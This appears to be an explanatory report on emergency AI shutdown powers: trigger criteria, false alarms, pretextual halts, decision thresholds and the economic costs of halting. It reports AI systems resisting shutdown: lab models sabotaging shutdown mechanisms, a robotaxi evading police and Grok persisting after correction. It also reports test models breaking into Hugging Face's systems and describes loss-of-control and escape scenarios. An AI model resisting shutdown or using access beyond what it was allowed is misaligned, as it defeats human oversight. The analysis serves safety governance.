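# Emergency AI Shutdown Powers: Trigger Criteria, False Alarms and Abuse

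## What an emergency AI halt is and the ways it can go wrong

An emergency AI halt means stopping one or more AI systems because somebody believes it is dangerous to let them run. A government may order the halt, or the company that operates the system may decide on it alone. Legislators and journalists usually talk about a "kill switch", by analogy with industrial safety systems. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, in *AI Kill Switches* (2026), point to refineries and chemical plants, where such systems stop a process when hazardous conditions appear.

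Engineers at a chemical plant settle in advance which readings will shut the process down, but nobody has agreed on an equivalent list for AI. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study that runs from escalators to AI agents, Perez (2026) argues that a working halt needs both a switch and rules about who may use it, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts. A trigger is the event or finding that permits or requires a halt. A trigger that is too loose causes unnecessary halts, but making it too strict means that necessary halts come too late.

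Three developments made emergency AI halts a practical question in 2026. In June the US government ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it would have to switch both off for every customer. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that in July, models OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and that Hugging Face contained the attack without knowing who was behind it. Meanwhile, members of Congress began introducing shutdown bills. One of them, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or fully shut down a system, according to Rep. Lieu's office.

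### How a model reaches its users

A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. A developer produces the weights by training, a long computation on thousands of specialised chips. The trained model can then answer requests, which engineers call inference. Copies of the weights sit on servers in data centres. When someone types a question into a chat window, the question travels over the internet to one of those servers, which computes a reply and sends it back. The user never holds the model, so an operator can withdraw it from everyone at once.

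Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, distinguishes the developer who trains a model, the deployer who serves it and the user who sends it requests, and notes that these are often different parties. For example, a hospital's booking assistant might use one company's model, a second company's software and a third company's data centre. Open-weight models are the large exception to central control. Anyone can download the published weights and run them on private hardware, so there is no central server to switch off.

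A halt is more complicated for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, an email account or a company database. Perez stresses that the model only produces text. If someone asks it to send an email, it writes a request, and an ordinary program with access to the account sends the email. This helps when stopping an agent, because revoking a password or cutting a connection will stop the program whatever the model writes. But it also means that both the program and the model have to be stopped. Shutting down the program's server leaves the model available to every other customer, and if only the model is blocked, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received.

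Perez counts at least six places where a halt can act:

- the model's output
- the program's connections to tools and services
- the server that runs the program
- the servers that run the model
- the chips
- the electricity supply

Different parties usually control them, from the model's provider to the power utility, and each has its own weakness. A program that loses one tool may find another route. Cutting the power may destroy logs that investigators need. No halt at any of the six can recall a sent message or reverse a completed payment. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* gives the engineering position that AI systems have no single shutoff point.

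The view that people can "just switch off" a dangerous AI is still right in many cases. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts it for a model on known infrastructure and lists its assumptions: people notice the danger in time, they can reach the components responsible, and stopping those components does not create a greater hazard.

### How wide a halt can reach

The narrowest halts stop particular uses of a model without withdrawing the model itself. The software firm MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can stop a single request, a session, one agent or a whole company account, according to Axios. A broader halt withdraws a model entirely. The June order had this scope, and Anthropic's other models stayed online. Halting everything one company runs would make sense if the suspected fault lay in something its models share, such as a compromised network.

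A halt can also extend beyond a single company to all frontier models, meaning the most capable ones of the day. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) uses "Halt" to mean a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying such systems, which might last decades. Its "Off Switch" is the technical, legal and institutional machinery that governments would need to impose a Halt on demand, and it argues for building this even while people disagree about using it.

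The broadest kind of emergency halt shuts down all AI computing. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) outline a plan for a world that reacts only after serious harm, in which governments might shut off AI chips completely. They think a dangerous system would be fairly straightforward to shut down if it remained inside data centres. If it had spread across personal computers, they are unsure whether it could be shut down at all. The measures they list for further research include shutting down parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic pulse weapons to disable electronics over a wide area, either of which would itself be a disaster.

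The scope of a halt also depends on whether it restricts training or inference, a distinction Barnett and colleagues make. Halting inference cuts off current users immediately. Halting training doesn't affect them, but it does little about a dangerous model that already exists.

A halt does not always have the scope that its order describes. The June directive concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so everyone lost access. Feldgoise and colleagues advise officials to look for the least disruptive measure that will end the incident. If a known customer is misusing a commercial model, blocking an account or internet address may be enough. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator noticing may require several broader measures at once. The advice is sound, but it assumes that somebody knows where the activity is coming from, and the Hugging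 Face case shows that the victim may not know.

### The four outcomes

Whatever the scope, a decision about a halt can turn out in four ways.

| | The danger is real | The danger is not real |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | Justified halt | False alarm |
| No halt, or a halt too late | Miss | Justified inaction |

"False alarm" also covers a warning that calls for a halt when there is no danger, even if nobody acts on it. The table assumes that a halt works, but in practice a justified halt may stop only part of the activity.

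Perez illustrates both errors with a very simple emergency halt, the red stop button on an escalator. Early one morning in February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. The riders' failure to press the button, which was within easy reach, was a miss. The opposite error, stopping the escalator unnecessarily, can also hurt people because the abrupt stop may throw riders off balance.

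Reducing one error tends to increase the other. A conspicuous escalator stop button saves people but invites pranks, and no signage prevents both problems. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its buttons because it feared pranks, and ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Boston's authority responded to McCluskey's death with a campaign urging people to press the button. When the same escalator trapped a second rider that July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

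Some of these outcomes are hard to tell apart even in hindsight. The feared harm does not occur after either a justified halt or a false alarm, so the two may never be distinguishable unless investigators can reconstruct what the system was about to do. A miss causes visible damage, but no one would think to record a case where inaction was justified. Anyone who tries to learn from the public record of halts and non-halts is therefore working from a biased sample.

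### Honest mistakes, pretexts and provoked halts

An emergency AI halt called without a real danger can be a mistake or a deliberate abuse. Suppose the fire alarm rings in an office block and the staff go outside. From the pavement, they can't tell whether a detector reacted to burnt toast, a manager pulled the handle and claimed to smell smoke to break up a union meeting, or a thief set off the alarm to empty the building.

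An emergency AI halt can go wrong in at least three ways. In an honest false alarm, whoever halts the system believes in a danger that does not exist. In a pretextual halt, someone cites safety to hide another motive, such as hurting a competitor or silencing a critic. In a provoked halt, an adversary fakes or stages a warning sign, and the official who orders the halt may be acting in good faith.

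AI halts are harder to judge than fire alarms because the evidence is often secret. Sometimes there is good reason for this, since publishing a method for defeating a model's safeguards also gives it to attackers. Honest and dishonest officials can therefore issue the same statement, citing national security and giving no details. For example, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government had not disclosed the text of the June order, and argues that public guidance on the threat would end speculation about the government's motives. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the government and the company gave conflicting accounts and were openly at odds politically, and that there was no independent technical standard for deciding who was right. None of this proves the order was a pretext, and an official acting on a pretext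 may still be right about the danger.

Telling these cases apart requires knowing a person's motives and the origin of a signal. Both take time to establish, while someone deciding whether to halt a running system may have minutes. Motives come out through litigation, leaks or memoirs, if at all. Technical origins may emerge sooner, but OpenAI identified its models as the source of the Hugging Face intrusion five days after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

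### Base rate, standard of proof and burden of proof

The same fire alarm illustrates three ideas about evidence. The first is the base rate, which is how often the danger occurs, regardless of any particular warning. In a building that has a real fire once in ten years, a detector might catch nearly every fire but also sound for no reason on one day in a hundred. Over those ten years the staff will hear about 36 false alarms and one real one, so any given alarm has less than a 3 percent chance of meaning fire. If the same detector were in a workshop where something catches fire every hundred days, about half the alarms would be real because the base rate is higher.

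Nobody knows how often AI systems resist being stopped, which is the most feared AI behaviour. Perez examined 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm and found only two in which a system did so: a robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and a 2025 episode in which the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political fixation into unrelated answers after its operators' first attempts to correct it. This count doesn't give a rate, because the database behind it collects reported harms, with little information on quiet successes and none on how many AI systems ran without trouble.

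Laboratory results do not fill the gap, because the rate of shutdown resistance depends heavily on the situation the experimenters construct. Perez compares experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs with a test built from realistic, benign scenarios, where the rate of resistance was about 16 percent. A falling number of incidents would not settle the matter either, since a more capable system might be better at avoiding detection.

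The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before an authority may act. A whiff of smoke justifies pulling a fire alarm. Firefighters should have somewhat stronger evidence before they break down a locked door, and a court needs far stronger evidence to convict someone of arson. Everyday rules often require little evidence for emergency action. London's railway byelaws, which Perez cites, forbid people to activate an emergency system "without reasonable cause", a test that someone who makes an honest and sensible mistake can still meet.

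The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a fire warden searches a building after an alarm and still can't tell whether there is a fire. Under one rule, everybody stays outside until the warden can show that the building is safe; under another, everybody goes back to work unless the warden can show that it is burning. The outcomes are opposite even if both rules require equally strong evidence. OpenAI has adopted a version of the stricter rule for its own agents, according to Axios, which reports that staff who receive an alert must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. In the ambiguous cases that make halts difficult, the default can matter more than the exact wording of the standard.

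### Loss of control, and why the dispute about it does not settle the matter

Much of the demand for halting powers comes from fear of loss of control, which means that an AI system pursues aims its operators did not intend and they cannot readily stop it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Perez quotes, defines the risk similarly, as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Barnett and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which such systems disempower humanity and perhaps cause its extinction.

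People disagree sharply about how likely this is. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a poll in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity. Sceptics can point to Perez's incident record, which consists overwhelmingly of deepfakes, defamation, biased classification and misinformation.

Even someone who thinks loss of control very unlikely has reason to want a trigger rule. Governments and companies already have ways to halt AI systems and have used them, so somebody will decide when to halt them, on some evidence, with or without a rule. Such a sceptic should worry most about false alarms and pretexts, and a written trigger protects against both. Someone who thinks loss of control likely should worry about misses, and will want officials to know beforehand what obliges them to act. There are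 also other possible reasons for a halt. The June order concerned what people might do with a model, and an ordinary software fault in a widely used agent could justify a halt too. The likelihood of loss of control affects where the trigger should be set, because the rarer the danger, the stronger a warning must be before it makes the danger probable.

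## How likely must the danger be to justify a halt?

An improbable danger can justify a halt. Office workers leave when the fire alarm sounds, even if they expect a false alarm, because going outside takes ten minutes and staying in a burning building could kill them. A rule for AI systems can be based on the same comparison, between the harm of an unnecessary halt and the harm of leaving a dangerous system running.

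### The threshold probability

The rule uses four quantities:

- p, the probability that the danger is real, given what the decision-maker knows at the time
- L, the loss if the danger is real and nobody halts the system
- e, the share of that loss that a halt would avert
- H, the cost of the halt itself

If the operator lets the system run, the expected loss is pL. Halting costs H for certain and still leaves whatever harm the halt comes too late to prevent, so the expected loss is H + p(1 − e)L. Halting is therefore cheaper on average when

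p × e × L > H

Dividing both sides by eL gives the threshold probability, H/(eL), above which halting has the lower expected loss. L and H can be in any unit they share, so an operator who can't value either in money can still estimate how many times worse a miss would be than a false alarm. Meteorologists use much the same ratio to decide whether a frost forecast justifies protecting a crop.

The share of harm that a halt would avert, e, is easy to overlook. If a halt averts only a tenth as much harm, the danger must be ten times as likely to justify it. This matters because the most feared AI systems are the ones that people could not readily stop. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the existing arguments that AI systems would resist shutdown need substantial further assumptions and evidence before they support fears of an existential catastrophe. If Thorstad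 is right, e stays fairly high and even a late halt may be worthwhile. If the pessimists are right, e falls quickly once a system starts to spread, which is a reason to halt early but not a reason to order an expensive halt after the system has escaped.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a halt causes a loss of 10 units, the danger would cause a loss of 2,000 if nobody intervened, and a halt averts 60 percent of that loss. The threshold probability is 10/(0.6 × 2,000), or 0.83 percent.

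Suppose the danger arises on one day in 10,000, and a detector catches 95 percent of real dangers but also sounds on 1 percent of safe days. In a million days, the detector would sound on 95 of the 100 dangerous days and 9,999 of the 999,900 safe ones. So 95 of the 10,094 alarms would be real, and the probability p that the danger is real after an alarm is 0.94 percent.

That is just above the threshold, so the operator should halt at every alarm, even though more than 99 percent of alarms are false. There would be about 3.7 halts a year, costing 37 units and averting an expected loss of 42, for a net gain of about 5. This small gain would become a loss if the detector sounded on 1.2 percent of safe days instead of 1 percent. It could also disappear if false alarms made people slower to respond to later warnings, an effect the example leaves out.

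Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, does this kind of updating with odds, which makes it easier to see how much a warning adds. Kaur multiplies the starting odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the danger is real divided by its probability if it isn't. Here the alarm is 95 times as likely on a dangerous day as on a safe one, so the odds of danger rise from 1:9,999 to about 1:105. A high detection rate doesn't by itself make a warning informative. Kaur gives the case of a test that draws harmful output from 90 percent of unsafe models and also from 90 percent of safe ones, so its result doesn't change the odds that a model is unsafe.

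Reassuring evidence can be just as weak. Kaur considers a safety test in which 520 prompts produce no harmful answers, and compares two possible harm rates, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. The likelihood ratio is 0.77, so the result lowers the odds of the higher rate by only about a quarter.

### Checking before halting

Now suppose the operator can check each alarm before acting, and the check confirms 90 percent of real alarms and wrongly confirms 5 percent of false ones. The damage continues during the check, so e falls from 60 to 50 percent.

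| Invented example, per year | Halt at every alarm | Check first |
|---|---|---|
| Number of halts | 3.7 | 0.2 |
| Chance that a given halt meets a real danger | 0.94% | 14.6% |
| Expected loss averted | 41.6 | 31.2 |
| Cost of halts | 36.8 | 2.1 |
| Net gain | 4.8 | 29.1 |

Checking averts less harm because it is slower and wrongly dismisses a tenth of the real alarms. It still does much better overall because it reduces halts from nearly four a year to about one every five years. The table assigns no cost to the check, but checking would keep its advantage at a cost of up to 6.6 units per alarm, about two-thirds of the cost of a halt.

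Checking first remains better unless the delay cuts e below about 11 percent, so the result depends on how fast e falls. If e started at 60 percent and halved every hour, investigators would have nearly two and a half hours to check. If it halved every ten minutes, they would have about 24 minutes. Pausing briefly during the check can do slightly better than either column of the table. If the pause cost 1 unit per alarm and kept e at 60 percent, the net gain would be about 32 units a year.

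### Option value, for and against a halt

Waiting can be valuable because it keeps a choice open until more is known, a benefit economists call option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in the same year, analyzed it for irreversible decisions such as developing wild land. A planner can put off flooding a valley for a reservoir but can't undo it, so one who ignores the chance of learning more will flood too readily. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later applied similar reasoning to companies, which may do well to postpone an investment they can't recover even when its expected return is positive.

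Uncertainty can also favour intervening, because doing nothing is sometimes the irreversible step. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) gives the example of a lake where nutrients from sewage feed algae. If the authorities treat the sewage and later learn that the lake was never in danger, they can allow the discharges again. But if they wait too long, another species may replace the trout, which may not return even after the water recovers.

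Fisher and Hanemann correct the usual comparison by asking how much future information is worth under each choice. Applied to an AI system, their correction changes the rule to

p × e × L + V(halt) > H + V(run)

where V(halt) is the value of what people may learn after halting, and V(run) is the value of what they may learn while the system keeps running. Information has value here only if somebody can still act on it. If the danger would do all its harm within minutes, V(run) is close to zero and uncertainty favours a halt. V(halt) shrinks when a halt is hard to reverse, and then uncertainty favours waiting.

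Some costs of a halt are irreversible. A patient who needed an AI-assisted service today may get no benefit from its return next week, and customers who switch to a competitor may stay there. Halting can also reduce what investigators learn, because switching off an AI agent ends the behaviour they want to observe. Fisher and Hanemann assume that information arrives at the same rate whatever the authorities choose, which is reasonable for research on a lake but can fail for an AI agent.

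In the invented example, suppose the operator bears the full cost of any halt, even after restarting early. Being able to check the alarm first creates two thresholds. If p is below 0.056 percent, the alarm isn't worth checking. Between 0.056 and 3.1 percent, the operator should check first. Above 3.1 percent, it is better to halt immediately. Without a check, the threshold for halting was 0.83 percent.

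A government can also pay to have the option of halting later. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), recommends this when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is. For AI, this would mean paying in advance for monitoring, trained staff and rehearsed shutdown procedures. The proposal to build an "Off Switch" before governments agree on whether to use it rests on the same reasoning. But the option loses its value if e has fallen sharply by the time anyone uses it.

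### When to stop gathering evidence

Investigators rarely have a single check that gives a yes-or-no answer. They read logs, call the operator and look for other explanations, and at some point they have to stop. While working on industrial quality control during the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a method for deciding when to stop checking.

In Wald's sequential test, the investigator starts with a likelihood ratio of 1 and multiplies it by the likelihood ratio of each new finding. The investigator sets two boundaries beforehand, acts if the running ratio reaches the upper one, stands down if it reaches the lower one, and otherwise looks for another piece of evidence. If α is the tolerable rate of false alarms and β the tolerable rate of misses, the boundaries are approximately (1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α). Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the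 same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

Suppose investigators tolerate false alarms in 5 percent of safe cases and misses in 10 percent of dangerous ones. The boundaries are then 18 and about 0.105. Suppose also that each suspicious finding is three times as likely when the danger is real, and each innocent finding three times as likely when it isn't. The investigators then halt the system once suspicious findings outnumber innocent ones by three, and stand down once innocent findings outnumber suspicious ones by three.

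The tolerable error rates should depend on the harm each kind of error would do and on the base rate of the danger. A conventional error rate such as 5 percent can be a badly misleading standard when the danger is rare. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 18 raises the probability of a one-in-a-million danger only to about 1 in 55,000, which may be far below the threshold for a halt.

Wald's calculation also assumes that the findings are independent and that delay is equally harmful at every step. Ten alerts from one faulty sensor shouldn't count as ten findings. If e is falling, the boundaries should move closer together, so that investigators accept weaker evidence as the chance to prevent harm runs out.

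When time is short, the choice of test matters more than the number of repetitions. Kaur compares a procedure that succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones with a fixed list of prompts used to detect a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. One failed attempt with the first procedure gives as much reassurance as about 4,400 prompts that draw no harmful response. Kaur's figures are illustrative, and nobody has shown that a test for loss of control can separate unsafe models from safe ones this well.

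### The precautionary principle

All of this assumes that somebody can estimate p, but often nobody can with any confidence. The precautionary principle is the best-known proposal for such cases. It has many versions, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes two influential ones. The 1992 Rio Declaration states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The 1998 Wingspread statement calls for precautions even when science has not fully established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

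The threshold rule already satisfies the Rio version, since it can recommend a halt when the danger has less than a 1 percent chance of being real. The Wingspread version is stricter, and its burden of proof may be impossible to meet when harms are rare. Kaur calculates that, for any harm rate below roughly 1.4 in 100,000, finding no harm in 100,000 prompts would not even halve the odds that the model has that rate rather than one half as large. If a regulator demanded such proof from prompt tests alone, safe models would fail as well as dangerous ones.

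More generally, *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2002) objects that precautions carry risks of their own, so a principle that forbids every risky step also forbids the precaution. If an AI system helps dispatch ambulances, both running it and halting it might be dangerous, and the strong precautionary principle rules out both. Sunstein thinks the principle seems helpful only because people notice some risks and neglect others. They give more weight to the losses from a new activity than to the benefits it would have brought, and more attention to vivid disasters than to duller ones. When a halt is considered, the feared attack is easy to picture, while the people who would have benefited from the system may never know it.

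Stephen Gardiner's reply, in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), is to restrict the principle to cases where a particular decision rule makes sense. The rule is maximin: compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the conditions that Gardiner adapts from the philosopher John Rawls:

- nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes
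- the decision-makers care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees
- the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes
- the threats are realistic

The invented example shows why maximin needs restrictions. The worst outcome of a halt is a loss of 810, which is 10 for the halt itself plus 800 for the 40 percent of the danger it fails to avert. The worst outcome of carrying on is a loss of 2,000, so maximin favours a halt. But both losses are the same when the detector is silent, so an operator who followed maximin would keep the system off permanently and have no use for a detector.

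Minimax regret, another rule in the encyclopedia's survey, gives the same result. It compares how much worse each choice could turn out than the best choice in hindsight. A needless halt could cause a regret of 10 and a miss a regret of 1,190, so the rule favors halting whether or not there has been an alarm. Any rule that ignores probability has this problem.

Gardiner's second condition limits the principle most when it is applied to AI. The condition probably holds when a company pauses one experimental agent for an hour, but it fails for a model that millions of people use, because they care a great deal about what they would lose. Sunstein returned to the argument in *‘We simply do not know’* and objected that it risks triviality, since of course people should remove a possible catastrophe if they give up almost nothing by doing so. Eliminating the worst-case scenarios for AI, by contrast,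 would mean giving up extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. This is a strong objection to using maximin for broad halts. The trivial version is still useful for narrow halts, because it lets a junior employee stop an experiment when little would be lost, without first defending a probability estimate.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that Gardiner's principle captures people's intuitions even about the standard environmental cases, and argues instead for a collection of precautionary practices from navigation. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends giving worse scenarios extra weight even when their probabilities are known. This approach is easier to combine with an alarm system, because an official who counted the loss in the invented example double would halve the threshold, to 0.42 percent, but would still have reason to treat an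 alarm day differently from a quiet one.

In *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, Hopster (2021) holds that a greater catastrophe requires less evidence. The threshold formula has the same property, because doubling L halves the required p. But Hopster also requires a threat to reach a minimum level of plausibility before its size counts. Fears that 5G networks cause enormous health damage fall short of this minimum, because they seem to have no credible scientific basis.

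### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

The threshold formula contains no such minimum, so if L is large enough, even a tiny probability justifies a halt. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger asks for a wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. The victim doesn't believe the promise, but the reward is so large that even a tiny chance that the mugger is honest makes handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

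An AI version needs only an anonymous email claiming that a model is about to kill everyone. If everyone's death counts as a loss of a trillion units and the other numbers stay as before, the threshold for halting is about 1 in 60 billion. Nobody can estimate probabilities that precisely, and an operator who took the formula literally might halt the model whenever a crank sent such an email.

The economist Martin Weitzman found a related problem in climate policy. Some risks have a "fat tail", meaning that the probability of a loss falls only slowly as the loss grows. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of losing 2,000 units, a 0.2 percent chance of losing 20,000 and a 0.04 percent chance of losing 200,000. These contribute 20, 40 and 80 units to the expected loss. If the pattern continues, each larger loss adds twice as much as the one before, and the total grows without limit. The result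 of a cost-benefit analysis then depends largely on how large a loss the analyst includes before stopping.

Hopster's plausibility floor deals with the email, but someone has to decide where to put the floor. Whether a risk passes it also depends on how people divide up the risk. The invented danger has a 1 in 10,000 chance of arising on any given day, so a floor of 1 in 1,000 would exclude it, but over a year its probability is about 3.6 percent, which is well above the floor. A sensible floor would therefore apply to the whole period in which the system will run. Hopster also discusses how to combine a probability with doubts about the model that produced it. The same question arises for an AI detector whose false-alarm rate comes from laboratory tests, since the rate in a real emergency may be quite different.

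Another way to handle the email is to consider its likelihood ratio. Cranks write such messages whether or not a model is dangerous, so an email without details barely changes p. If the expected loss already justified stopping the system before the email arrived, the operator should not have been running it, and that would be an argument for a lasting restriction. An emergency halt needs new evidence that the situation has changed. The model might also be about to prevent a disaster, and without evidence there is little reason to count only the remote possibilities that favor a halt.

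### When estimates differ a hundredfold

People disagree about L by far more than a factor of a hundred. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) sets the lower limit for an AI catastrophe at dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, while human extinction would kill around eight billion people.

Estimates of p are just as contested. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats a probability of catastrophe of 10 percent or more as a reasonable assumption if countries don't coordinate, partly because governments would seek an agreement only if they were already worried. The figure therefore describes the situations in which governments would seek an agreement more than it measures the danger in general. It also isn't the p in the threshold formula. A 10 percent chance spread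 evenly over twenty years is about 1 in 70,000 per day, and that daily chance rises only when there is a warning.

The table below varies the two disputed numbers in the invented example. The base rate changes by a factor of a hundred from the top row to the bottom, and the loss by the same factor from left to right. The detector, the check and the cost of a halt stay the same. Each cell gives the best response to an alarm, followed by the net gain per alarm from halting at once and from checking first.

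| Danger arises on | L = 200 | L = 2,000 | L = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day in 1,000 | Check first (0.4; 6.6) | Halt at once (94; 77) | Halt at once (1,032; 780) |
| 1 day in 10,000 | Check first (−8.9; 0.3) | Check first (1.3; 7.9) | Halt at once (103; 84) |
| 1 day in 100,000 | Ignore (−9.9; −0.4) | Check first (−8.9; 0.3) | Check first (1.4; 8.0) |

Two officials whose views match the top-right and bottom-left cells disagree nearly ten-thousandfold about how much harm a halt would avert. One would halt at once, and the other wouldn't even check the alarm. No procedure is likely to reconcile them after a single alarm. But checking first is the best response in five of the nine cells, and once a check has confirmed the alarm, halting is worthwhile in eight. Better evidence can therefore settle much of the dispute about what to do, even if people still disagree about the underlying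 risk.

Averaging the estimates is of limited help because the most alarming one dominates the result. If all nine cells were equally likely, halting at once would gain an average of about 134 units per alarm, which seems to overwhelmingly support a halt, but about 86 percent of that gain comes from the top right cell. In this example, a needless halt can never lose more than 10 units, while a successful one can save thousands.

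Sunstein suggests break-even analysis for cases where people know the range of outcomes but not the probabilities within it. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, it is worth adopting because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. Applied to the table, this method would support a halt only if even the lowest credible values of p and L made it worthwhile. They don't here, and rarely will when p and L are each uncertain by a factor of a hundred. Break-even analysis is more useful for low-cost measures. If a brief pause cost 0.01 units and averted the same share of the loss as a full halt, it would be worthwhile in every cell.

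H can also be disputed, particularly between rival countries. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states developing superintelligence and calculates how severe a catastrophe must be before each prefers pausing to racing. That level depends on how far ahead one state is and whether its rival also pauses. A government that expects its rival to keep racing will include the lost lead in H, and a tenfold increase in H raises the threshold tenfold.

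## What halting AI would cost in money and lives

The worked example used an invented cost of 10 units for a halt. To estimate the real cost, an analyst has to work out how much output comes from work that uses AI, what share of that output people couldn't produce by hand or with older software, and how long the halt would last. The analyst also has to estimate how far the loss would spread to other industries and how much the recovery would add to the loss or offset it.

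Suppose an insurer's 100 claims handlers use an AI system to read documents and draft letters. Each handler settles 20 claims a day with the system and 17 without it. A five-day halt would delay 1,500 claims, or 15 percent of the work, even though the handlers use AI on every claim. Garages waiting for the insurer's approval would also lose work. Once the system is back, the handlers could clear the backlog with a few weekends of overtime, so the insurer's main cost would be wages, plus lost business from any customers who left in the meantime.

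### How much work depends on AI

Surveys of AI use help only with the first step, and their results differ widely because they count different things. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. In the round that ended on 4 October 2026, 24.6 percent of all businesses and 27.6 percent of those in health care and social assistance said they had, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The figure is higher for large firms, at 40.7 percent of those with at least 250 employees, according to Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026). Weighting firms by their number of employees therefore raises the result considerably. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18 percent of firms used AI around the start of the year, but that they accounted for 32 percent of employment.

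Other measures are higher. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites an index from the finance company Ramp in which 55.9 percent of businesses paid for an AI product in September, though the index covers only businesses whose transactions Ramp can see. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of their firms used AI. All of these surveys cover businesses and leave out government offices.

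Nine in ten of the same executives reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years, which is some evidence that a halt would cost little. But a firm can lose more when a tool is withdrawn than it gained by adopting it. A clinic that replaces its booking software with an AI agent may save only a little money, but if the agent stops, the clinic may be unable to book anyone because it no longer has the old software or anyone who remembers how to use it.

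### How a loss spreads between industries

Economists have long used input-output tables, which Wassily Leontief developed, to record how much each industry buys from every other. In the early 2000s the engineer Yacov Haimes and colleagues adapted them to study disruptions. Their measure, inoperability, is the percentage of its normal output that an industry can't produce. In its simplest form the model is

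q = c + Aq

where c lists the direct losses in each industry, A is a table of how strongly each industry depends on the others, and q lists the final losses.

In an invented example, a halt directly cuts output by 10 percent in software services and 5 percent in banking. Each percentage point lost in software services reduces banking output by another 0.2 points, and each point lost in banking reduces software services output by another 0.1. Solving for both effects together gives a final loss of 10.7 percent in software services and 7.1 percent in banking. The indirect loss is larger for banks because they depend more on the other industry.

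The method assumes that every industry needs its inputs in fixed proportions, so it tends to overstate the effects of short disruptions, in which firms can draw on stocks, find another supplier or postpone the work. It can also understate the effects, because it uses industry averages. Hospitals may spend very little on transcription software on average, even though a particular hospital can't discharge patients without it.

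A study described in Deloitte's *The economic impact of disruptions to Internet connectivity* (2016) estimated that each dollar of revenue that a manufacturing sector lost in an internet outage would cost connected sectors a further 66 cents. (Deloitte prints "0.66 cents", apparently a slip.)

### Estimates per day of lost GDP

The best-known estimates of what internet shutdowns cost use a simpler calculation. *Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year* (West, 2016) multiplies a country's GDP by the fraction of the year the internet was off and by the internet's share of the economy. For regional shutdowns, it also multiplies by the share of the population affected, and for blocked apps it uses 0.23 percent of GDP in place of the internet's share. It then applies a multiplier of 1.54 to include the business that internet activity supports elsewhere. The $2.4 billion total covers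 81 shutdowns in 19 countries. Governments ordered many of these shutdowns to suppress protest.

West also estimated that a week without the internet would cost the United States at least $54.1 billion. About $21 billion of this is direct loss, and the rest comes from a multiplier based on research into how many other jobs each internet job supports. Most of those jobs would still exist after a week's interruption, so the multiplier may overstate the loss. But West left out lost tax revenue, lower worker productivity and damage to business confidence, and considers the total conservative.

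Deloitte, commissioned by Facebook, estimated the cost of an internet shutdown from statistical links between internet use and economic growth. For a highly connected country, it put the cost at $23.6 million a day per 10 million people, which is 1.9 percent of daily GDP in one of its examples. At 1.9 percent of GDP, the week-long US shutdown that West considered would cost about $6.7 billion, an eighth of West's estimate. Deloitte notes that its method may overstate the cost of very short shutdowns because the growth studies measured the internet's effects over longer periods.

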